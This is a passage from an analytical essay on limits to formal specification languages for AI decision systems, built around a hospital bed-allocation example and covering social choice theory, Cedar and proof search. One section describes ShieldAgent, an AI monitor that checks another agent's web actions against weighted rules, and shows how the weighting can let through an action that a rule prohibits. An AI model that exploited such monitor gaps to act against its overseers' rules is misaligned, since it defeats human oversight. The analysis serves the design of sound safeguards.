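2. The parties' concerns differ in logical form.
3. The form depends on the party's position. The operator, meaning whoever runs the system, mostly needs capacity limits and deadlines, which a checker can judge on one run at a time. People subject to the system's decisions need comparison with others, privacy and a way to appeal.
4. A demand that a party cannot state does not constrain the outcome.

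If all four are true, a rule that treats everyone alike on paper puts the people with the least control over the system at the greatest disadvantage. Discrimination law already covers this kind of unfairness, such as a minimum height for a job, which excludes more women than men.

### The party that needs no formula

Under a safety-only limit, the hospital rejects "eventually answered" whoever submits it, so in that sense the limit applies equally. But the hospital's management, as the operator, doesn't have to submit anything. If it wants more income, it can choose a policy that brings in more, and no language limit applies to that goal.

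Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model this asymmetry in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treat an AI system as a function that takes an input and the stated preferences of n stakeholders and returns an outcome. The company that controls the system is not one of the n stakeholders, because it chooses the function. They then ask which axioms from voting theory such a function satisfies. Anonymity, for example, requires the function to treat all stakeholders alike, and they point out that a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. A language limit can likewise treat all stakeholders alike without taking any of their preferences into account.

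*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues more generally that specifying an AI system is a political choice, because it settles whose values the system can take into account. It warns that modelling constraints "may take away space for stakeholders" to express or protect their values. It argues that a model should be both computationally tractable and normatively defensible, and that designers should ask which objections the model makes impossible to raise, and for whom that matters. The paper is mainly concerned with the model, which can exclude a party before any language limit does. If the hospital's world model doesn't record postcodes, the equality body can't demand equal treatment across postcodes in any specification language.

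Dobbe and colleagues also separate verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which asks how it behaves where people actually use it. A language limit restricts what the hospital can verify. The danger for patients is that others take a proof that the policy meets the accepted demands as evidence that it is acceptable overall. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels for dissent throughout a project and to keep open the option of not building the system. Their argument is conceptual, though, and they don't measure who loses from particular modelling choices.

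Bachmann and colleagues note that developers who choose a model's architecture can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. Developers could likewise say that a demand would take too long to check, and patients are in a poor position to dispute that. The claim would be false for the ombudsman's demand, which takes about 20 seconds to check.

### Does the form follow the position?

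The six hospital demands differ in form, but the same concern can be written in more than one form. For example, the ombudsman's demand becomes a safety property once the designers label the states from which a review is reachable. The operator's analysts build the world model, so they can add any label the operator needs, while the ombudsman has to ask for one.

The third premise has some intuitive support. Whoever runs a system can look through its records and change what they dislike, whereas a patient sees only her own case. She may want to know how the hospital treated others like her, what outsiders can learn about her, and whether she can still have a person review her case again, and these questions all concern more than a single run.

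But many of the most serious demands patients could make are safety properties. For example, the hospital must never give penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, discharge anyone without a doctor's signature, or place a newborn on an infectious ward. A safety-only limit still allows all of these demands. Patients who can't state a comparison lose something important, but they keep the guarantees most likely to save their lives, and a patients' association that could have only one kind of guarantee might well choose this kind.

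Powerful parties also have demands that the limits exclude. The health regulator is one of the most powerful parties at the hospital, and none of the limits allows its bound on added harm. The company that supplies the allocation software may want a guarantee that competitors can't work out its rule from the published bed figures. A drug company running a trial may want a guarantee that nobody can infer from the bed allocations which patients receive the drug. Both demands concern information flow, like the data protection officer's. Researchers developed much of the theory of such demands for computer security, where firms and governments are major customers.

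Being unable to express the same kind of demand may still harm some parties more than others. The software company can protect its secret with contracts, or refuse to supply a hospital that publishes detailed figures, but an infected patient can stay out of the figures only by refusing the bed.

Who is disadvantaged also depends on which limit the designers choose. The safety-only limit excludes the patients' association's open-ended demand, GR(1) allows it, and a bounded horizon mostly affects people who suffer slow harms. Of the four demands that all three limits exclude, three protect people subject to the system's decisions. However, the example's six demands illustrate different logical forms, so that count is not evidence of how often real patients need each form. The third premise is plausible, but it has the least support of the four.

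### Three policies

Suppose the operator can choose among three policies, and we can score each one for the operator and for the patients:

- Policy A uses postcodes to predict who will leave quickly, and fills the beds with those patients. The operator gets 10 and the patients get 1.
- Policy B makes the same offer in every case with the same clinical data and the same number of free beds, and admits milder cases on quiet nights. The operator gets 7 and the patients get 5.
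- Policy C admits a patient exactly when the clinical score is at least 70, even if half the beds are empty. The operator gets 4. The patients get 5, as under B, because the milder cases that B admits would have done equally well at home.

The operator picks the policy it likes best among those that meet every accepted demand. The result depends on what the equality body can submit:

| What the equality body can submit | Policies left | Operator's choice | Operator gets | Patients get |
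|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about equal treatment | A, B, C | A | 10 | 1 |
| Equal treatment itself | B, C | B | 7 | 5 |
| Only the fixed threshold of 70 | C | C | 4 | 5 |

If the equality body can submit nothing about equal treatment, the patients lose 4 points and the operator gains 3. If it can submit the threshold, which is a trace property stronger than equal treatment, the patients do as well as under B, but the operator loses 3 points compared with B and nobody gains. Pareto efficiency, one of the axioms Bachmann and colleagues discuss, rules out an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Policy C fails this test because B is better for the operator and no worse for anyone else. Policy A passes because any other policy would make the operator worse off, but Bachmann and colleagues note that an outcome can be Pareto-efficient and still terrible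 for everyone except one party.

An operator that limits the language for its own benefit therefore takes a risk. Let p be the probability that the equality body thinks of the threshold and submits it. With the limit, the operator expects 10(1 − p) + 4p, or 10 − 6p. Without it, the operator gets 7. The limit benefits the operator only if p is below one half. An operator that expects competent opponents should prefer to let them state exactly what they want.

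Under the limit, the equality body could still get B by submitting B's admission rule, which is itself a trace property. But it would have to know in advance that B exists and that the operator prefers it to C. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, find a similar effect in auctions that restrict what participants can express in their bids. A modest number of bids can be enough to reach an efficient outcome if bidders know one another's valuations, but otherwise it may require bids on every possible package of goods.

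They also describe cases in which a restriction helps. In auctions for advertising positions on a search page, letting advertisers bid separately for each position allows stable outcomes in which the seller earns nothing. Asking each advertiser for a single bid removes those outcomes. So a richer language isn't always better, because it can give parties more ways to manoeuvre against one another.

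Dütting and colleagues use a condition, due to the economist Paul Milgrom, that we can adapt as a test for language limits. A limit passes if no party could do better by submitting something outside the permitted language while all the others stay within it. A limit that passes adds no stable outcomes that the richer language didn't already have. In the three-policy example, an equality body that has thought of the threshold could not do better with a richer language, since the patients get 5 either way. If no permitted demand secures equal treatment, a richer language would gain the patients 4 points, and the limit fails the test.

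### When an unstated demand still counts

The operator chose A in the first case because A gave it more than B did. If B had given the operator 11, it would have chosen B without being asked, and the limit would not have disadvantaged the patients. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether the excluded concern conflicts with something the operator wants.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI agent whose objective includes only some of them. Every attribute uses up a shared resource. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, each omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included one, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

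Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. If we assume that no value can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each. An agent that pursues only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so the total falls to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no upper limit, provided an attribute missing from the agent's objective can fall far enough.

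At the hospital, the parties' demands are constraints, and the operator optimises for its own ends. The same reasoning applies only if equal treatment uses something the operator could use elsewhere, such as beds that could go to patients who leave quickly. The theorem also assumes thorough optimisation, and a hospital that picks from three proposals at a committee meeting falls far short of that. The gap will probably narrow as AI systems get better at searching for policies.

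The model also leaves out the law. A hospital that discriminates by postcode may face a lawsuit, an inspection or a newspaper article, whether or not its specification mentions equal treatment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare their problem to incomplete contracts, which fail to cover every situation because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and drafting takes effort. Courts can fill some of the gaps in a contract, and they could perhaps do the same for a specification. But a patient first has to discover the discrimination by comparing her case with others, which she usually can't see.

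### Crowding out and empty promises

Removing the limit could also hurt weak parties, because checking takes computing time, which may run out. Suppose the hospital has 100 hours of computing time. The software supplier employs several logicians, who submit 200 demands about pairs of runs, each taking half an hour to check. The equality body then submits a single demand, which would also take half an hour, but it goes unchecked because the supplier's demands have used up the whole budget.

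This objection is strong, but limiting the language does little to address it. Under a safety-only limit, the supplier could submit 1,200 demands with 30-hour deadlines, each taking five minutes to check, and still use up the 100 hours. The objection better supports limiting each party's computing time, whatever language it writes in.

Another objection is that an unchecked promise protects nobody. If the hospital accepts the data protection officer's privacy demand but no tool can prove that a model of this size meets it, the operator can choose any policy and claim that it complies. The officer is then no better off than under the limit, and the public may wrongly believe that a guarantee exists. If the hospital openly refused the demand, the officer would at least know to look for protection elsewhere.

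This is right about proof, but a demand can also matter even if it can only be tested. Suppose the hospital has accepted the equality body's demand without being able to prove it, and an auditor has a probability q of detecting policy A. If caught, the operator has to switch to B and loses a further f points as a penalty. Choosing A then gives the operator an expected 10(1 − q) + q(7 − f) points, compared with 7 for choosing B at once. The operator prefers B if q(3 + f) is more than 3, so with a 50 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of just over 3 points is enough. Without a written demand, the auditor has nothing to test against and no clear reason to impose a penalty. An unproved demand can therefore still protect people if violations are easier to find than compliance is to prove, and Pacheco's tests suggest that this is often true of leaks.

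### How much can a party block?

An accepted specification gives its author an absolute veto, but a language limit makes that veto available only on some subjects. Once the nurses' capacity demand is accepted, the operator can't choose a policy that overfills a ward, even if the other nineteen parties want one. The equality body is limited to trace properties, so it can't veto unequal treatment without also ruling out acceptable policies.

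Social choice theorists have studied how much veto power a group can reasonably have. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) considers a society that rules out unacceptable options and chooses among the rest later, much as the hospital does. It cites Hervé Moulin's 1981 result that no rule can guarantee every group a veto over more than its share of the options without sometimes leaving none. Twenty parties with absolute vetoes can easily rule out every option, as the nurses and the emergency department did when their demands conflicted.

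Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's idea to protect minorities. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. The required share is one minus the group's share of the voters, so larger groups can block more options.

Suppose seven of the twenty parties speak for patients and disapprove only of policy A, while the other thirteen rank A above B above C and disapprove only of C. A simple majority rule would permit A, with thirteen approvals, and the operator would choose it. The seven parties are 35 per cent of the voters, so under the minority rule they can block a policy if they prefer more than 65 per cent of the policies to it. They prefer two of the three, about 67 per cent, to A, so they block it. Six parties would need more than 70 per cent, so they could not block A. The thirteen can block C in the same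 way. Nobody disapproves of B, so it is the only policy left.

Nobody has to write a formula under this procedure, which makes it attractive to parties whose concerns don't fit a permitted language. But the seven parties have to know that A treats patients unequally, and they can find that out only by comparing runs. Voting on whole policies changes who decides, but somebody still has to list the options and find out what each one does. A synthesis program also chooses among far more policies than any party could rank.

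### Whose requirements get written down?

No published study appears to examine whether language limits exclude some kinds of party more than others. The survey behind the 55 patterns can't be used to find out, because it covered only demands that somebody had already formalised. Bachmann and colleagues do not restrict the form of the stakeholders' preferences, and they say they present no empirical study. The nearest evidence is about who gets to influence a system at all.

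*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) covers 80 research articles whose authors reported involving stakeholders in an AI project. All 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds, and none let them reject the use of AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. One researcher admitted that the team had started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out the groups it most wanted to benefit.

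Formal demands would fall in the same category as objectives and thresholds, which few of these projects opened to discussion. If these projects are typical, most affected people lose their say long before anyone chooses a logic. Other AI projects probably offer even less participation, since these were advertised as participatory.

Commercial software development looks similar. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies. Customers took part directly in working out the requirements in 15 cases, and real end users did in two. One interviewee said that when stakeholders were in conflict, "at the end the person with money decided".

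Even when users do take part, they may not have equal weight. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes a project in which nine people rated the requirements for modernising an old system. Four of them represented the Dutch users and one represented all the German users. The organisers assumed that anyone who missed the deadline agreed with their colleagues. Fewer than 20 per cent of the requirements received the same rating from at least 80 per cent of the raters, so a different choice of raters could easily have changed the priorities. Some people are represented only by stand-ins. In one educational AI project, for instance, teachers had to think as if they were children to help design a system for children, according to *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021).

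These findings also suggest that any disadvantage could instead come from weak parties' lack of expertise and access, whatever the language. *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (2019) argues that formal methods need mediators who can translate between formulas and ordinary descriptions, and that nobody should start a formal process without paying for them. A software company can hire such people, while a patients' association may have to rely on a volunteer. If that is the main barrier, a richer language could widen the gap, because only parties with experts would use the new operators.

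### A study that would measure the effect

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who put safety constraints on a system report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations. Researchers could answer the last question for a limit on specification languages in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers would collect demands in ordinary words at several hospitals, before anyone mentions a formal language. For each demand, they would record how important it is to the person who made it and whether that person runs the system, works with it or is subject to its decisions. Logicians who don't know where a demand came from would then work out which limits allow it, and whether it can be rewritten exactly on the hospital's existing model. If 10 per cent of operators' demands and 30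 per cent of patients' demands fell outside a limit, about 62 demands from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers would need more in practice, because demands from the same person tend to be alike.

A count of excluded demands doesn't measure how much anyone loses. In the second stage, groups of real stakeholders would submit demands for a simulated hospital, and a program would find the operator's best permitted policy. The researchers would randomly assign each group a limited or a rich language, with or without expert help writing formulas. If the language is the main barrier, patients will do badly with the limited language even when they have expert help. If expertise is the main barrier, help will improve their results with the limited language, and a richer language without help will change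 little.

In *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm simulated the auctions in which search engines sell advertising positions. The loss from the standard auction was greatest when some advertisers wanted the top positions and others the middle ones, and when advertisers had small profit margins. Allowing one extra bid, for a premium class of positions, removed almost all of the loss in every setting they studied. A similar hospital study could add one kind of demand at a time, beginning with comparisons of two runs, and record how much each party gains or loses.

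The argument that the limits systematically disadvantage patients would be much weaker if patients' demands fell outside the limits no more often than operators' did, or if operators chose the same policies with or without the limits.

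## What can replace a single fixed limit?

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is an example of a fixed language limit that works. It is used for authorization, which means deciding who may do what in a computer system. One Cedar rule might permit doctors to override a bed allocation on their own ward, and another might forbid interns to do so. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always takes precedence over a "permit" rule.

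### What Cedar leaves out, and what it gains

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains which features the language's designers gave up. Cedar has no general loops. A rule can test whether something belongs to a set or a group, but it can't search a collection for a member that meets some condition. It can match text only against simple wildcard patterns and multiply a number only by a constant.

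Suppose a nurse may read a record only if one of the patient's doctors is on duty. If each doctor's entry records their duty status, a Cedar rule can't check each of the patient's doctors in turn. The hospital has to keep a separate list of doctors on duty, and the rule can then test whether that list overlaps with the list of the patient's doctors. A rule is also evaluated on only one request at a time, with the data supplied at that moment, so it can't express "always" or "eventually".

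In return, a program can translate any Cedar rule that passes a type check into a formula for an SMT solver, which searches for numbers, strings and sets that make it true. The translation is sound, so the solver misses no violations; complete, so it reports no false ones; and decidable, so a solver can always reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were still working on machine-checked proofs.

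In Cedar, a group can contain other groups but never itself, even indirectly. Cedar's rules have no loops or searches, so each rule can refer to only a few people and groups. The translation for the solver therefore forbids circular membership only among those few, and the designers proved that this is enough. A formula that forbade it for all groups would make the problem undecidable, so the solver might time out or answer "unknown".

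With the translation, developers can check whether a new set of rules allows the same requests as the old one. In one to-do list application, a rewritten set looked equivalent, but the comparison showed that an intern could no longer see his own lists. On three example applications, such comparisons took about 45 to 134 milliseconds. Rego, a competing language, lets people write more complex rules, but no program can decide in general whether two sets of rules in a language of its type are equivalent. Cedar answered requests 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego on the three examples, although Cedar's designers chose the examples and ran the tests themselves.

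Cedar limits the language of the system's own rules, so people can still ask questions that no Cedar rule could state. For example, they can ask whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. They could also test for equal treatment by having the solver look for two patients who differ only in postcode and get different answers. This test involves two requests instead of one and should need no "for all". If the hospital's admission rules were simple enough for Cedar, the equality body could probably get an exact answer quickly. But a policy that plans bed use over many hours wouldn't fit in Cedar.

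### Translating documents into temporal rules

Parties could also write ordinary prose and leave it to a program to fit their demands into the permitted language. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, do this for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their system, ShieldAgent, is itself an AI agent that watches another one:

1. The language model GPT-4o extracts separate policies from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, and turns them into LTL rules.
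2. It revises the rules so that a program can observe whether each basic statement is true, and splits compound rules into the smallest possible parts.
3. It merges statements and rules that have similar meanings. Human experts may then correct the result.
4. Training gives each rule a weight.
5. Before the watched agent acts, ShieldAgent finds the rules for that kind of action, uses search tools and other models to decide which statements are true, and calculates whether the action is acceptable.

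Each step can lose part of a demand. "Staff treat patients with dignity" has no observable equivalent, so step 2 would have to replace it with something narrower, such as a ban on insulting messages. Splitting a rule can change its meaning, as it did with the landing gear requirement. Step 3 might merge "urgent" with "emergency", even though a hospital distinguishes them.

The weights in step 4 can turn a prohibition into one consideration among several. ShieldAgent compares acting with not acting, and gives each a probability proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. Suppose the nurses' capacity rule has weight 2, a rule that urgent patients get a bed has weight 3, and the only decision is whether to put an urgent patient on a full ward. Acting satisfies the urgent-patient rule and gets e³, about 20.1, while not acting satisfies the capacity rule and gets e²,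 about 7.4. The probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent, so ShieldAgent allows the action the nurses prohibited unless the user has set a safety margin above 46 percentage points. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would block many harmless actions.

On its own benchmark of about 3,000 samples, ShieldAgent judged 91 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 83 per cent for the best alternative. It raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of cases and missed about one in ten violated rules. When it supervised an agent on the software site GitLab, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23 to 51 per cent.

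The equality body gains little from writing its rules in prose, because the rules still describe a single agent's run. "Treat equal patients equally" would have to be replaced by a rule such as "never mention the postcode when refusing a bed", which a discriminating policy can easily satisfy.

### Letting the computing time rise gradually

In synthesis, designers used to have to switch to a much slower general LTL tool if even one demand fell outside GR(1). *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) presents a method that accepts any LTL demand and is meant to slow down only gradually as more demands fall outside GR(1).

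Their program keeps the step-by-step conditions as a symbolic game, as GR(1) tools do, and builds automata only for the remaining part, which can be any LTL formula. It translates this formula into a single deterministic automaton, then into a chain of simpler ones. Each automaton accepts only runs that the one before it accepts. A run satisfies the formula if no automaton accepts it, or if the last one to accept it is even-numbered.

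For a GR(1) demand, the chain has two automata, and a run complies if an even number of them accept it. The first accepts runs that break a guarantee, and the second accepts runs that break both a guarantee and an assumption. If a run keeps every guarantee, neither accepts it, so it complies. If it breaks a guarantee but no assumption, only the first accepts it, so it fails. If it breaks a guarantee and an assumption, both accept it, so it complies.

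The program turns the chain into nested loops like those in the GR(1) algorithm. Two automata give three loops, and each further automaton adds one. The demand that the hospital eventually stop using corridor beds for good doesn't fit into GR(1), but it also needs only two automata. The first accepts every run, and the second accepts those in which corridor beds stay empty from some point on. The method also allows the nurses and the emergency department to have separate "infinitely often" assumptions.

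Ehlers and Khalimov tested the program on 80 problems about lifts, a chip's bus controller and a delivery robot. The problems had up to 77 yes-or-no variables, and the time limit was one hour. Some were pure GR(1) problems, and others included demands that needed five or seven loops. The general LTL tool Strix was slower because it tries to list the game's states one by one, and 77 variables allow about 10²³ combinations. The new program was roughly ten times as fast as the usual method based on a single automaton.

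On the GR(1) problems, the program was about as fast as a specialised GR(1) tool, but only if we leave out the time for building the first automaton. For a lift with 20 floors, building it took 650 of the 670 seconds. The program also only determines whether a suitable policy exists and doesn't yet construct one. All 80 problems had a solution, and Ehlers and Khalimov wrote some of the harder versions themselves. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential, as it must be for any method that covers all of LTL.

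LTL can't express equal treatment, so this method doesn't help the equality body. The method also doesn't assign computing time to the parties whose demands add it. If one party's demand adds two loops, all twenty parties wait longer for their joint policy.

### A budget for each party

The limit can be on computing time. If the hospital divides its 100 hours equally, each of the twenty parties gets five hours and can use any language that the tools accept. The patients' association and the ombudsman need about 20 seconds each. The equality body's strict demand takes about half an hour on the model with 20 postcode groups. The software supplier can still submit 200 demands, but they use up only its own five hours.

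The disadvantage of a budget is uncertainty, which Cedar's designers avoided by leaving out "for all". Under a syntactic limit, a party knows in advance whether the hospital will check its demand, but under a budget, the data protection officer may find out after five hours that the check of her privacy demand hasn't finished. The hospital then needs a rule for unfinished checks. If it counts them as failures, any party can block every policy by submitting a demand that is too hard to check. If it counts them as passes, the operator has a reason to choose policies that are hard to check. So the hospital would need to record such a demand as unproved and handle it another way.

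The operator's analysts also build the model, and their choices affect how long a check takes. If they add a yes-or-no fact that may not legitimately influence an allocation, such as whether the patient has private insurance, the equality body's check must compare four times as many pairs and takes 2.2 hours instead of 33 minutes. A second such fact raises the time to 8.9 hours, which is over the five-hour budget.

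The hospital can prevent this by setting the budget as a multiple of the time a simple check takes on the same model. The nurses' capacity check takes ten seconds, so a five-hour budget is 1,800 times as long. With the two extra facts, the capacity check takes 40 seconds and the budget grows to 20 hours, so the equality body's demand fits again. The total grows to 400 hours, which the operator pays for because it chose the larger model.

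Budgets work less well for synthesis, because the time a demand adds depends on which other demands are already there. If the parties join one after another, the last may seem to add a lot of time only because it came last. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide joint costs, would assign each party the average time it adds over all possible orders. For twenty parties, that requires knowing the synthesis time for about a million subsets of the parties, which would take far more computing than the synthesis itself.

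### Weaker guarantees for richer demands

The hospital could also accept every demand and vary the strength of the guarantee. It would prove what it can, test or monitor the rest, and state which method it used for each demand.

The Cedar team works this way on its own software. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team proved, for example, that a "forbid" rule always takes precedence. But the production code is nearly 16,000 lines of another language, Rust, and the team considered proof tools for Rust not yet good enough. So a program generates millions of random inputs and tests whether the model and the production code give the same answers.

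The team found four bugs while working on the proofs, including one that could keep the model's rule checker running forever and would have been hard to find by testing. They found 21 others through testing, eight of them in the parts that read and format rules, which the team had not modeled in Lean. The team also sometimes tests a property before trying to prove it, so a demand can start with a weaker guarantee and get a stronger one later.

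For equal treatment, the hospital could use the auditor's test with pairs of invented patients. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs all get equal offers, the hospital can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one pair in 1,000 would get unequal offers. This takes 6,000 runs of the policy, however large the world model is. The result applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the test pairs, so the hospital would have to repeat the test if its mix of patients changed.

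Several such tests together give less confidence than one. If twenty demands each have a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64 per cent. To keep the overall chance at about 5 per cent, the hospital needs 99.75 per cent confidence for each demand. That only doubles the testing, from about 3,000 pairs to 6,000.

Monitoring the real hospital is less informative for this demand. A monitor can compare only patients who arrive, and two patients with identical clinical data may be rare. It also finds unequal treatment only after it has happened. The patients' association's demand sets no deadline, so no finite wait can violate it, and a monitor could at most report requests that have been open for a long time.

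Tiers could bring back the imbalance between the parties in a milder form. If the nurses get proofs while the equality body and the data protection officer get test results, the people who depend on comparisons between runs still have weaker protection. But they have something on record that an auditor can check, which they wouldn't have under a fixed limit.

### Asking only for yes or no

Parties could also judge proposals without writing any demands. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), a program proposes lotteries over a menu of options, such as a 90 per cent chance of one and a 10 per cent chance of another, and the parties only accept or reject each one. The program must either find a lottery that everyone accepts or show that none exists.

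A lottery over several options can be acceptable to every party even when no single option is. In one example, each of three options is rejected by at least one party, but all three parties accept a lottery that chooses among the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent.

Each party gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery over the options if the lottery's average value reaches the party's threshold. The program has no access to these values, so it first queries the party about each option alone. It then runs a binary search over mixtures of a rejected option and an accepted one to find the point where the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 such points determine exactly which lotteries the party accepts.

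The program works out a party's boundary only if that party rejects a proposed lottery. It then proposes a new lottery that respects all the boundaries found so far. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest step between possible values. Choo and colleagues also give a randomised version that needs far fewer boundaries when there are very many parties and few options. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of parties.

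For the hospital's twenty parties and the three policies A, B and C, the number of questions is manageable. If values come in steps of 0.01, finding each turning point takes about 14 questions. One party then needs about 31 questions, and all twenty need at most about 830, including the checks of each new proposal. But, as with voting on whole policies, the equality body first has to find out that policy A uses postcodes, so the parties have to do the investigation that a formal check would have done.

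The equality body can express an absolute veto on A by setting its threshold at 1 and valuing A at 0 and the others at 1. But it can't express every view about fairness. Suppose two equally ill patients compete for the last bed, and the menu has one policy favouring each. The equality body rejects both policies but would accept a coin toss between them. In the model, the value of a mix always lies between the values of its parts, so a party that rejects both options must reject every mix. The program would conclude after two questions that no acceptable lottery exists. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to this way of valuing lotteries in 1967. The hospital could avoid the problem by adding the coin toss to the menu as a separate policy.

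Mixing can also lead to unequal treatment. If the hospital draws lots between B and C for each patient, two patients with a clinical score of 65 may get different answers on the same quiet night, even though each policy alone treats equal patients equally. Drawing lots once a month for the whole hospital avoids this within each month.

### What AI proof search can and can't reduce

The better AI proof search that Ammann hopes for in ARIA's programme could greatly reduce the typical time for a check, but it can't remove the worst case for synthesis. LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for any algorithm that always answers correctly, including an AI system. If a formula with five parts takes 2³² steps, a search a thousand times as fast can do about 2⁴² steps in the same time, but a formula with six parts may take 2⁶⁴.

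AI search is more promising where a proof is hard to find but easy to check. An AI system can guess a ranking function, or a set of safe states that the policy never leaves, and a small program can reject wrong guesses, so the parties don't have to trust the AI system.

Equal treatment may have a very short proof. Suppose an AI system proposes that two copies of the hospital that start with the same case differ only in postcode until their cases differ. A checker can confirm this by examining one step. If the copies differ only in postcode before the step, the policy must make the same offer in both, and afterwards they must either still differ only in postcode or have different cases, which ends the comparison. If the policy never receives the postcode as an input, the offers are automatically the same, and the second condition holds if the model records nothing else that isn't allowed to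 matter. This avoids listing up to 10¹² pairs of states. If a neural policy does receive the postcode, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which is again exponential in the worst case.

For the data protection officer's demand, the AI system would have to propose a rule for choosing the partner run hour by hour. In Beutner and Finkbeiner's random tests, a partner chosen without knowledge of the future was enough in nearly every case where the tested demand held, so such rules may often exist. But some true demands probably have no short proof, and a better search wouldn't help with those. If a search fails, the officer doesn't learn whether the hospital leaks her patients' data or the AI system missed the proof.

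A party with a better AI system would get more of its demands proved. The hospital could offer the same system to everyone and count its use against each party's budget. How much time AI would save is uncertain. The Cedar team's proofs are more than three times as long as the model they are about, so AI would have plenty of work to take over, but the length of the proofs isn't evidence of how well AI systems would do that work for a hospital.

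### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What bounds the cost | What a party can say | Who pays | Evidence | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, as in Cedar | The grammar of the language | Rules about one request | Parties whose concerns don't fit | Strong for authorization, where it is in wide use | Probably checkable if the policy itself fits the language |
| Documents turned into rules, as in ShieldAgent | Checking only the rules for the current action | Anything in prose, but the rules keep only part of it | Parties whose meaning gets lost | Moderate, from the developers' own benchmark and three others | Only a weak substitute |
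| Gradual synthesis | The number of automata, though the worst case is still doubly exponential | Any LTL demand | All parties, through a longer joint synthesis | Moderate, from a prototype on 80 problems | Not expressible |
| Budget per party | A number of hours | Anything the tools can read | Parties whose checks don't finish | Weak, since it rests on calculations for an invented model | About half an hour, within the budget |
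| Tiers | The size of the test | Anything that someone can prove, test or monitor | Parties that get the weaker guarantee | Strong for Cedar's software, untested for a hospital | Under 1 pair in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Accept or reject | The number of questions | Yes or no to a proposed lottery | The parties, who must investigate each option | Theorems about parties with fixed thresholds | A veto on policy A, if the equality body knows what A does |
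| AI proof search | Nothing in the worst case | Any formal demand | Whoever runs the AI system | Weak so far | A short proof if the policy never sees the postcode |

A hospital can combine several of these approaches. The equality body's random test should come first because it takes only seconds. If the test finds two equal patients with different offers, the policy has failed and no one needs to spend five hours on a proof. If it finds none, the hospital can use the equality body's budget to look for a proof, with an AI system if it has one. If the budget runs out before it finds one, the equality body keeps the test result as its guarantee, and the hospital can try again when the tools improve.
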